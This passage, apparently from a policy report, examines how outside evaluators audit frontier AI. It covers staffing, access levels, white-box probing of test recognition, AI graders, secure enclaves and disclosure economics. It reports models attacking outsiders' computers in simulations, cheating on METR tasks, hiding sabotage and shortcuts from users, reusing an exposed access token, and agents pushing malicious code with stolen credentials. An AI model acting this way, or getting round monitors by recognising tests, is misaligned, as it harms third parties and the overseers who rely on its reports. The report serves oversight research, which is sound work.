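| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
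| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Järviniemi and colleagues would not confidently attribute the improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 to better alignment, because the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two investigations disagree on this point.

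Some evidence suggests real improvement. When the newer Anthropic models held back from an attack, they mostly reasoned that it was harmful or out of bounds, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. But a model that suspected it was being tested might also reason that an attack was harmful or out of bounds, so AISI's caution seems right.

Anthropic is better placed to find the cause. It could train versions of a model with and without a particular method and compare them. The AISI researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing the task too strongly, but say they lack the training information and experimental data to be confident. Anthropic could also judge how well its own monitoring would have worked. When it analyzed an earlier incident, it found that its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's false reasoning made its actions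 look justified.

Neither investigation is fully independent confirmation of the other, because the teams shared findings throughout and worked from the same transcripts, which a few researchers on each side could read unredacted. Each organisation also had its own conduct to explain. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for a separate review.

AISI's earlier work shows the same limit on what an outside test can establish. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's methods for testing whether models sabotage the work they are given. AISI called the results encouraging but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its tests might not catch this. More skill could reduce that problem, but some of it would remain even for the people who built the model.

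### Where the people are and what they cost

Few people can do work like this, and developers want to hire the same ones. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR could raise the money it needed but could not find enough people. METR then had 35 staff and offered salaries of up to $503,000, according to a summary by the Chinese financial site 金融界, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Barnes wanted a team many times larger.

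METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI companies. In *METR DFIR Role*, the security blogger Ottenheimer (2026) noted with some scorn that METR advertised a cyberforensics post in September at $402,048 to $578,583. He added that METR had disclosed that same week that somebody had stolen one of its access keys and used about $600,000 in computing credits over three weeks before anyone noticed. The criticism is fair, and it is a reminder that evaluators need ordinary security staff as well as researchers.

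Governments pay less. AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered up to £145,000, more than half of it a special allowance on top of the normal civil service salary. Geoffrey Irving, who became AISI's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI. In 2023 the British government gave the taskforce that became AISI an initial £100 million. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute that became CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency that specialises in measurement. At METR's top salary, $10 million would pay about twenty people for a year, with nothing left for computers.

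Evaluators need time as well as money. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, some testers said they had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute was renamed in 2025, says light automated testing takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and thorough work by experts can take several more weeks. A tester with only days can do little beyond automated runs, and AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from those alone.

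Good tests are also getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cyber test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million for the flaws alone.

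### Who should develop which test

With so few capable people, it matters who does what. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a way to decide. The abstract mentions nine criteria, but the memo lists eight.

Four factors concern the risk: how rare the necessary subject knowledge is, whether the work requires secret information, how urgently somebody needs the test, and how well the candidate's incentives align with preventing the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, how much technical skill it takes, and how easily a public body could verify that the test works.

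A government would first use the criteria to rule out candidates who can't do the job, then weigh the speed and independence of the rest. If a capable candidate's interests differ from the public's, the government would also ask whether a public body would notice if the test didn't work.

Under one proposal, government institutes would develop tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the work may need classified information and deep access to the model. For studies of whether a model helps novices with unclassified biology, and for cyber tests that need only ordinary use of the model, the proposal is to fund several outside groups and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify.

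The scheme is sensible, though its conclusions can quickly become outdated. The memo says cyber tests require a medium level of skill and secrecy. If a useful test now needs unpublished software flaws, it also needs a large budget and tight security, which favours a government institute.

The question about noticing a broken test is probably the most useful part, because a developer with a conflict of interest can still contribute its expertise if somebody else can check its work. The overseer then needs fewer people who can invent tests, but it still needs some who can tell a good test from a bad one.

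### Ways to get more competence

A public laboratory such as AISI gives the overseer its own testers, who can handle secret information and don't rely on a company for their pay. Such a laboratory is expensive, and Thurnherr and colleagues worry that it does little for evaluators elsewhere and could become a single point of failure if a government cuts its budget. Hiring from METR or a university also doesn't increase the total number of evaluators.

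An overseer can gain expertise by seconding staff to the company that built the system. In October 2026 Anthropic took six METR employees into its offices, gave them company equipment and let them use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This isn't quite a secondment, since they still work for METR, but they should learn things that no published report would teach them. The drawback is that the six made up about a sixth of METR's staff as of the summer, and they can't examine other companies while they are there. A company can also lend its own specialists to an overseer, which brings in rarer knowledge but raises worries about their loyalty.

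Consortia let several bodies share tests and specialists, so each country needn't hire its own expert in every field. But members must spend time coordinating, and they lose some independence from one another. METR, for example, belongs to a US government consortium, partners with AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. If these bodies all approved the same model, their approvals might rest on the judgement of the same few people.

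Overseers can also subcontract to virologists, security testers or statisticians they need for only a few weeks a year. This is probably the cheapest way to cover many subjects. But somebody has to check the contractor's work, as the bank supervisors insisted in 2011 when they allowed banks to hire outside validators. A specialist partner built the tests behind Anthropic's four incidents, but a misconfiguration left the tests connected to the internet, and Anthropic took months to notice one of the incidents.

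Only training increases the supply of qualified evaluators. Public resources make training cheaper. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and governments could fund computing time for academics. A newcomer with these resources can run a standard test fairly soon, but learning to interpret a surprising result takes much longer and requires help from experienced evaluators, who are already short of time. Some trainees will leave for AI companies that pay several times as much, so a government may have to train two or three people for each one it keeps.

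## Access and tools supplied by the builder

Even skilled evaluators can test only what they have access to. Anyone can download some models and test them without permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR did without company involvement. But downloading a model doesn't reveal how its developer trained it, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't offer their leading models for download. Outsiders who want more access to those models than ordinary customers get have to ask the company.

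### What each kind of access can check

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list 37 sources of information that an auditor could use, from model weights to the minutes of board meetings. They fall roughly into seven kinds of access, each of which helps to check different claims:

| Access | A claim the overseer can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product refuses a certain dangerous request | What the model could do without its safeguards |
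| Version without refusals | The model lacks a dangerous skill | Whether it is underperforming on purpose |
| Visible reasoning | A harmful action was a mistake, not a plan | Reasoning the model doesn't write out |
| White-box access | Good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising a test | How training produced the behaviour |
| Training records | Nobody trained the model to hide its reasoning | Anything missing from the records |
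| Internal documents | The company's safety argument follows from its evidence | Whether staff do what the documents describe |
| Staff interviews | People follow the written procedures | What staff don't know or won't tell |

The public interface is better for refuting claims than for confirming them. One successful attack shows that a safeguard can fail, but a thousand failed attacks may only show that the attacker didn't think of the right one. An evaluator using the public interface also can't tell whether a model is refusing to design a weapon or is unable to. Testing that ability requires a version without refusals, which also shows how much harm the model could do if someone stole it or got around its safeguards.

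Visible reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working through a problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarises tests by AISI that show its value. In one test, AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks with impossibly high target scores. The model often described its own shortcuts as cheating in its reasoning, then played them down or left them out when it summarised its work for the user. In another test, AISI started the model partway through a task in which sabotage had already occurred. The model actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs, and in 76% of those runs it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it to the user.

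But a model's reasoning is good evidence only if training hasn't taught the model to disguise it. If a company penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway. An overseer who reads the reasoning but has no training records must therefore trust the company about how it trained the model. The company may itself be mistaken about this. In one review of Anthropic's work on sabotage risk, METR's follow-up questions helped the company notice internal miscommunications about whether its training methods might make reasoning harder to monitor.

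Documents can give a reviewer the company's whole argument. METR (2026) worked from an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 when reviewing it. But a document describes how a safeguard should work, and someone still has to test it. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, also revealed new vulnerabilities. Reviewers would probably not have found them by reading a description of the monitoring.

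Training records matter most after something has gone wrong. Without training information, AISI could only suspect a cause for Mythos 5's attack. In July METR set out what outsiders would need to investigate a misbehaving agent. According to The Decoder, investigators should ask whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's fix addresses the cause. They would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, which could take weeks or months.

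### Models that recognise tests

White-box access is the kind of access that developers restrict most tightly. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) that outside evaluators need it. According to the paper, models increasingly recognise tests and sometimes behave better when they do, and reading their reasoning helps only if they write down that they suspect a test. Apollo therefore argues that evaluators need the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to each word.

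Apollo and OpenAI have evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. When they removed remarks about being tested from the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

The evidence for unwritten test recognition comes from Anthropic, which applied probes, simple detectors of patterns in the activations, to Claude Mythos Preview. It found signs of unwritten recognition in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned a test in only 0.8%. With a later tool that translates activations into sentences, Anthropic found signs of recognition 16% of the time where the model had written nothing about it.

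White-box access could help explain why the retrained model made no attacks in 100 test runs. Training may have removed the tendency to attack, or the model may have recognised the test. An evaluator who can alter activations could find the pattern that accompanies test recognition, suppress it, and rerun the scenario. The attacks should return if the model held back only because it recognised the test, but not if training removed the tendency. Anthropic did something similar with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found that some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased.

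Suppressing a pattern may disturb the model in other ways, so the evaluator should also suppress an unrelated pattern of the same size and compare the results. If the attacks don't return, the evaluator may have suppressed only part of the recognition. Apollo says that signals in activations are harder to train away than signals in outputs. This is plausible, but it doesn't make activations a reliable test of whether a model is lying.

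Apollo also wants evaluators to assume that, in tests done without deeper access, a model's recognition that it is being tested always affects the results, which goes too far. When AISI saw Mythos 5 attack outsiders in 60% of simulated runs, such recognition did little to weaken the finding. White-box access matters most when the result is reassuring.

According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested for alignment in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo could not tell whether the newer model recognised tests less often or only wrote about them less often. In one assessment, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in around 70% of samples, so a model can recognise a test without knowing how to pass it.

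Apollo asks for the model's raw reasoning and activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and permission to fine-tune the model. It also asks that outside evaluators normally get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used. This is the most convincing of its requests, even though Apollo, as an evaluator, would benefit from it. A company that had to suppress its model's ability to recognize tests before trusting its own results can hardly say that outsiders should trust theirs without doing the same.

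### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) had fairly good access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's general release. OpenAI gave it access through an interface to the final model and a version without guardrails, and shared the raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied written answers to questions about its internal practices and a guide to setting up Codex, its software for coding agents. METR doesn't list activations or training records among the things it received, and doesn't state in its report how long it had the model.

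METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of software task, in skilled human working time, that it can complete half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

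- If cheating counted as failure, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If cheating counted as success, it was more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.
- If METR discarded the runs with cheating, it was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and that it did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other test scores and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The judgement seems reasonable, but OpenAI supplied the scores, and a trend is least useful for spotting a model that departs from it.

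The model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI had noticed and reported such incidents. METR took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

This is only partly convincing. Catching clumsy misbehaviour shows that somebody is looking, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch a model that hid its behaviour well. The reassurance also depends on OpenAI not having trained the model to produce innocent-looking reasoning. METR acknowledged that an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

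OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR says the staff were checking for confidential material and that their review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Under terms like these, a company can block more of an evaluator's report when it has shared more confidential material.

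METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and details of how the companies used and monitored AI. None had the right to approve the final report, though each could redact its own confidential information and leave the project without explanation. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very robust. It could not have reached that conclusion by testing public products, because the question was about what happens inside the companies.

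### How much an auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how confident their conclusions can be. They can also be read as a scale of how much the auditor accepts on the company's word:

| Level | What the auditor has | What it still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or more with several versions of one system, plus some documents | Most of what the company says about its training and practices | $300,000–$600,000 |
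| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to internals, samples of logs, incident records and interviews | That the parts it didn't sample resemble those it did, and that nobody is deceiving it | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring equipment works and nobody has corrupted it | Several million dollars a year |
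| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | Very little beyond the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Higher levels support stronger conclusions. After an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might say that three weeks of testing produced no evidence of a certain ability. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. At AAL-3, it could say that the company had not secretly carried out a large training run. Only AAL-4 is meant to be reliable even if the company takes every opportunity to cheat.

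METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly an AAL-1 audit, with some information about internal incidents that belongs at AAL-2. The evaluation would not satisfy the bank supervisors' 2011 guidance, which warned validators against treating the developer as their sole source. An AAL-1 auditor has evidence from sources other than the developer about what the model does, but almost none about how the company made it.

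In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of the year and considered the two highest levels out of reach for now. They described their cost estimates as very uncertain. Even so, several million dollars a year is a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing power, so a shortage of auditors is probably a bigger obstacle than the price.

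The scale is useful because it makes auditors state their assumptions. However, it combines time, access and method in one number, so an auditor with full white-box access for one week has no obvious place on it. Several authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo, so they have an interest in recommending more audits.

The paper also sensibly proposes that auditors count a refusal of access against a company unless the company has a good reason, much as accountants qualify their opinion when a client withholds records. This gives companies a reason to disclose information, at least when the auditor knows what to ask for.

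### Borrowed tests and shared mistakes

A developer may also lend an overseer its tests, the software that runs them and the models that grade the results. These tools save time and may be better than the overseer's own, but they may repeat the developer's mistakes.

Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws and the developer's tests miss 10% of them, or 100. The number that an overseer also misses depends on this product:

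P(both miss) = P(developer misses) × P(overseer misses, given that the developer missed)

Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws and the developer's tests miss 100 of them. If the overseer's tests also miss 10% of all flaws, and their mistakes are independent of the developer's, 10 flaws survive both checks, or 1% of the total. If the overseer reuses the developer's methods and misses 70% of what the developer missed, 70 flaws survive, or 7%. The borrowed tests may look just as good when judged alone, since they could also miss only 10% of all flaws, but they are worse because they miss many of the same flaws as the developer's tests. An overseer with much cruder tests, which missed 40% of all flaws but made independent mistakes, would leave only 40.

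Mistakes are independent less often than one might hope. Software engineers once proposed making programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions, running them side by side, and accepting the majority's answer. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and the researchers ran each one on a million test inputs.

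The versions were individually very reliable, and six of them never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such cases. On a few inputs, eight versions failed together.

The students had worked separately, so copying does not explain the result. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures to their causes in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. Sometimes several programmers had made the same logical error in a difficult part of the problem. Other times, they had made different errors that caused trouble on the same unusual inputs. Some flaws are therefore hard for everybody to find, so the 1% figure is a best case even for an overseer who borrows nothing from the builder.

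Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that they had tested only one hypothesis, that versions fail independently. They had not shown that a second version is worthless. A second test isn't worthless either, since missing 7% of flaws is better than missing 10%. Language models have now made extra versions easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with the method again. Evaluators could generate many versions of a test in the same way, but tests that all come from one model are likely to miss the same flaws.

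Developers have a good reason to supply some tools, since evaluators with poor ones may underestimate a model. Test results depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives an AI agent tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after mistakes. They also depend on the amount of computing used. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cybersecurity test in which performance rose by up to 59% when AISI let models write ten times as much text. OpenAI now advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models, and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex.

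Borrowing the developer's harness seems mostly beneficial, because it sets a minimum and the overseer can still try others. Tests that use the developer's tools can also be tough. AISI used OpenAI's Codex to build an attack on GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and the attack worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied.

Borrowing the developer's questions or scoring is riskier, because these determine what counts as a flaw. An overseer that repeats the developer's tests exactly can catch misreported results and errors in running them. But if the developer tests biological weapons skills with textbook questions, repeating the test will not reveal that it should have measured laboratory skill instead. The overseer needs some questions of its own, and people to read samples of the answers. When METR tested GPT-5.4, a first count suggested a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers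 then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

### AI models as graders

People can't read everything AI agents write, so evaluators often use one model to grade or summarise the work of another. The developer's newest model may be the most capable grader available, but it may excuse the behaviour the evaluator is trying to find.

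METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. Redwood Research adds that OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were outside the investigators' remit.

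The investigators had little time and many transcripts, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to read them, although GPT-5.6 Sol had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless description. The model that summarised the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second analysis, another instance wrote that the summary might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change. The investigators caught this example only because they checked. METR saw no specific evidence that either instance had understated the behaviour on purpose, but a sympathetic grader can mislead people without intending to.

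An overseer could use another company's model or an older one as the grader. That reduces the conflict of interest, but the grader may then be weaker than the model under test. Evaluators can have experts grade a small sample of answers, have a model grade a much larger one, and use the expert grades to correct the model's bias. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correction can reduce the number of expert grades needed by more than half.

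With unlimited machine grades, the evaluators need about (1 − ρ²) times as many expert grades as they would without them, where ρ is the correlation between the machine's grades and the true ones. If the grader is no better than the model it grades, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the evaluators still need at least about half as many expert grades.

Take yes-or-no questions, and suppose the model and the grader each answer 90% correctly. The grader marks an answer right whenever it agrees with the model. How much it helps depends on where its own errors fall:

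- If the grader errs only on questions the model got right, the evaluators need about 44% fewer expert grades.
- If half of the grader's errors coincide with the model's errors, they need about 20% fewer.
- If the two make exactly the same errors, the grader approves every answer and saves nothing.

A grader from the same family as the model is likely to be closer to the bottom of this list than one from another family. The theorem still allows for weaker graders where checking an answer is easier than producing it. A simple program can confirm that code runs, and a proof checker can verify a proof it could never have found. Evaluators can rely more on AI graders in such cases, and need human experts most where the grader has to know the answer itself.

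### Protecting the model and the test

Companies have real reasons to limit access. *Third-Party Assessments*, a 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, advises giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. It also says assessors should show that they can handle sensitive material before they receive any. It adds that repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and may be impossible if the tests depend on trade secrets.

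Outside testers have had security failures of their own. Besides the theft of its access key, METR disclosed that attackers systematically probed its public systems in 2026. It believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. Tests can also harm third parties. OpenAI describes an AISI cyber exercise in which GPT-5.6 Sol went outside the simulated network and reused an access token that another lab's agent had left exposed online. Giving more people access to a model without safeguards creates more opportunities for such accidents.

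However, it matters who decides what is "minimum necessary". A company can judge what is secret better than an outsider can, but it is badly placed to judge what an outsider would need to prove it wrong. Keeping everything in house does not guarantee security either. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier developers that have lost research secrets to theft.

Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions and answers private. Once these get into a model's training data, the model can score well from memory. A developer that knows the questions could also train for them, even without meaning to cheat. OpenAI itself recommends private or newly written tasks. But an evaluator that tests a model through the developer's interface has to send its questions to the developer's computers, where staff could in principle read them.

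A secure enclave can protect both secrets. It is a part of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted in memory while working on it, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. An evaluation would go roughly like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test and on which results may leave the enclave.
2. The developer sends the model's weights in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with its questions.
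3. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the program it has loaded. Each side compares this with the program it approved, and releases its decryption key only if they match.
4. The program tests the model and releases only the agreed results.

Anthropic and AISI have tried a version of this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, although Brundage and colleagues note that the trials used only small systems not in commercial use. Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The evaluator also needs proof that the model in the enclave is the one the company deploys, for example by comparing a fingerprint of its weights or a statistical signature of its answers.

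Deciding in advance which results an enclave may release also makes exploration difficult. If the enclave had released only GPT-5.6 Sol's score on METR's tasks, METR might have seen a time horizon above 270 hours and had no way to discover the cheating behind it. Evaluators need to read transcripts and change their questions in response, but the transcripts may contain trade secrets.

Companies considering a merger already handle similar problems by using a "clean team", which reads the other side's confidential files in a controlled room and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. AI evaluators could likewise read sensitive transcripts on the company's premises or on monitored laptops, and take away only their findings. This protects the company better than it protects the evaluators, because staff could see which files the evaluators open and work out what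 they suspect. It makes sense to run the secret tests in an enclave and read the transcripts on site, using a computer that the company can secure but not monitor.

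## What can be learned from an expert with a stake in the answer

An evaluator who reads transcripts at a company's office still has to ask the staff what an odd result means and whether anyone has seen it before. The staff usually know more than the evaluator and usually want a favourable report. Economists have studied conversations like this since the early 1980s, mostly between buyers and sellers. In their theory, a biased expert can be a good source, but how good depends on whether the listener can check the expert's statements and knows what evidence should exist.

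### Claims the overseer can't check

Suppose a developer's researchers say they are confident that a new training method removed a system's tendency to attack outsiders' computers, and the overseer cannot check. Economists call such statements "cheap talk" because making a false one is no worse for the speaker than making a true one.

If the overseer took every statement at face value, the developer would exaggerate a little. If the overseer subtracted the usual exaggeration, the developer would exaggerate more, so the overseer ends up learning nothing from precise statements. The overseer can still learn something from vague ones, because a developer with a poor system might want people to think it slightly better than it is, but not excellent. If people thought it excellent, they would use it where it is bound to fail, and the developer would share the blame.

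Crawford and Sobel (1982) made this precise in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In the standard example, safety s is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The overseer wants its estimate to equal s. The developer wants the estimate to equal s + b, where b is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the estimate and the one it wants. Suppose the developer says "low" when s is below some cut x, and "high" otherwise. The cut follows from the developer's own preferences:

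1. An overseer who hears "low" knows only that s is between 0 and x, so its best estimate is x/2. After "high" its best estimate is (1 + x)/2.
2. A developer whose s is exactly x must be indifferent between the two words. Otherwise developers just to one side of the cut would switch.
3. That developer wants an estimate of x + b, so x + b must lie halfway between the two estimates: x + b = (1 + 2x)/4.
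4. Therefore x = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut is at 0.3 and the overseer's estimates are 0.15 and 0.65. A developer at the cut would like an estimate of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. A third word is impossible because the same indifference at each cut makes every interval 4b, or 0.4, longer than the one below it, and three intervals of lengths L, L + 0.4 and L + 0.8 would add up to more than 1. If b is 0.25 or more, x is zero or negative, and the overseer learns nothing from the developer's words. Kono and Kandori (2021) fixed errors in the original proof in a corrigendum, but the theorem still holds.

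Having two possible words instead of none reduces the overseer's typical error (the root mean square) from 0.29 to 0.18. But "high" covers everything from 0.3 to 1, which is too wide a range to help a regulator decide whether a system is safe enough to release.

Better communication helps the overseer very little. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4*, part of an MIT course on game theory, that several rounds of talk or a neutral go-between can sometimes convey more information. But with a bias of b = 0.1, the best possible go-between reduces the average squared error only from 0.0308 to 0.0300. If the overseer's estimate is also its decision, such as how widely the developer may release the system, the best rule is to let the developer choose, up to a cap of 1 − b. This reduces the average squared error to about 0.009, because a small bias adds less error than losing the developer's knowledge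 would. The advantage shrinks as the bias grows and is gone by b = 0.5. Since most victims of a catastrophe would have no connection with the developer, its bias on the largest risks may well be that big.

Some cheap talk remains useful even if the developer wants the most favourable answer regardless of the truth. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, a seller has two goods, and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and doesn't care which good it is, so it can credibly say which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too. An overseer could likewise ask which of two safeguards is weaker. The answer is credible only while the developer has the same stake in both, and Wolitzky doubts that such answers would stay honest if the stakes differed even slightly.

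### Evidence a developer can withhold but not fake

An overseer can learn much more when the developer can prove what it says. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed sellers who can hide evidence but can't forge it. Suppose every developer has run a certain test, the overseer knows this, and results range evenly from 0 to 1. If only developers with results above 0.8 published them, the unpublished results would average 0.4, so developers above 0.4 would do better to publish too. The remaining results would then average 0.2, so developers above 0.2 would publish. This continues until only the worst possible result stays hidden.

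Economists call this unravelling. It works even without the developer's goodwill, provided the overseer always assumes the worst that is consistent with what the developer has proved. The *Hotelling Lectures*, a 2023 series on evidence in games, set out this rule.

People are not usually suspicious enough of what an expert leaves out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a disclosure game in which senders published favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were too trusting when senders disclosed nothing, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses about the withheld information. A regulator that reviews a few major systems a year, and rarely finds out how dangerous each one was, gets little such feedback.

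Developers may also withhold results to protect trade secrets. If publishing a result would reveal secrets worth c to the developer, measured on the same scale as the results, some developers will prefer to withhold the result and look bad. The general condition in Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* implies that, when results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, developers hide everything below 2c. If c is 0.1, they hide the worst fifth of results. Showing evidence to a few evaluators in a secure room lowers c, so developers may disclose results there that they would withhold if asked to publish them.

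### When the overseer isn't sure a test took place

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would cost their firms nothing to reveal. One answer is that outsiders can't tell whether the managers have any information. A developer with a bad result can then pass for one that never ran the test, because a developer without a result can't prove it has none.

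Let u be the chance that the developer did not run the test, and T the result below which it stays silent. A developer exactly at T must be indifferent, so T must equal the overseer's estimate after silence. That estimate is a weighted average. If there was no test, the average is 1/2. If there was a hidden result, the average is T/2. Hence

T = [u × 1/2 + (1 − u) × T × T/2] / [u + (1 − u) × T],

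which simplifies to T = √u / (1 + √u).

| Chance that the developer ran the test | Results it hides | Chance that silence conceals a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | Below 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | Below 0.09 | 90% |
| 99.99% | Below 0.01 | 99% |

Because of the square root, even a little doubt has a large effect. An overseer who is 99% sure that a test took place will still miss the worst 9% of results, which are the ones it most needs to see.

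Knowing which tests a developer must have run is therefore a competence in itself, and one that takes little technical skill. An evaluator who once worked at an AI company may know that nobody there would approve a release without a certain comparison, and can use that knowledge to get the result from the company, even without being able to run the comparison alone. This is a reason to hire former employees of developers, whatever their loyalties.

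### Choosing which results to show

A developer may test many versions of a system in many ways, then publish the few results that look best. Those results can all be true and still give a false impression of the system.

In an experiment reported in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), a sender knew whether a hidden state was high or low and saw several noisy signals about it. The sender chose which signals to show a receiver, who then guessed the state, and the sender gained from a higher guess. Both knew how many signals there were. When senders had three signals and could show all three, the correlation between the truth and the receivers' guesses was 0.59. When senders could pick three out of fifty, it fell to 0.15. Receivers understood that senders were choosing which signals to show but did not adjust for it enough, and their guesses were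 about 12 points too high on a 100-point scale.

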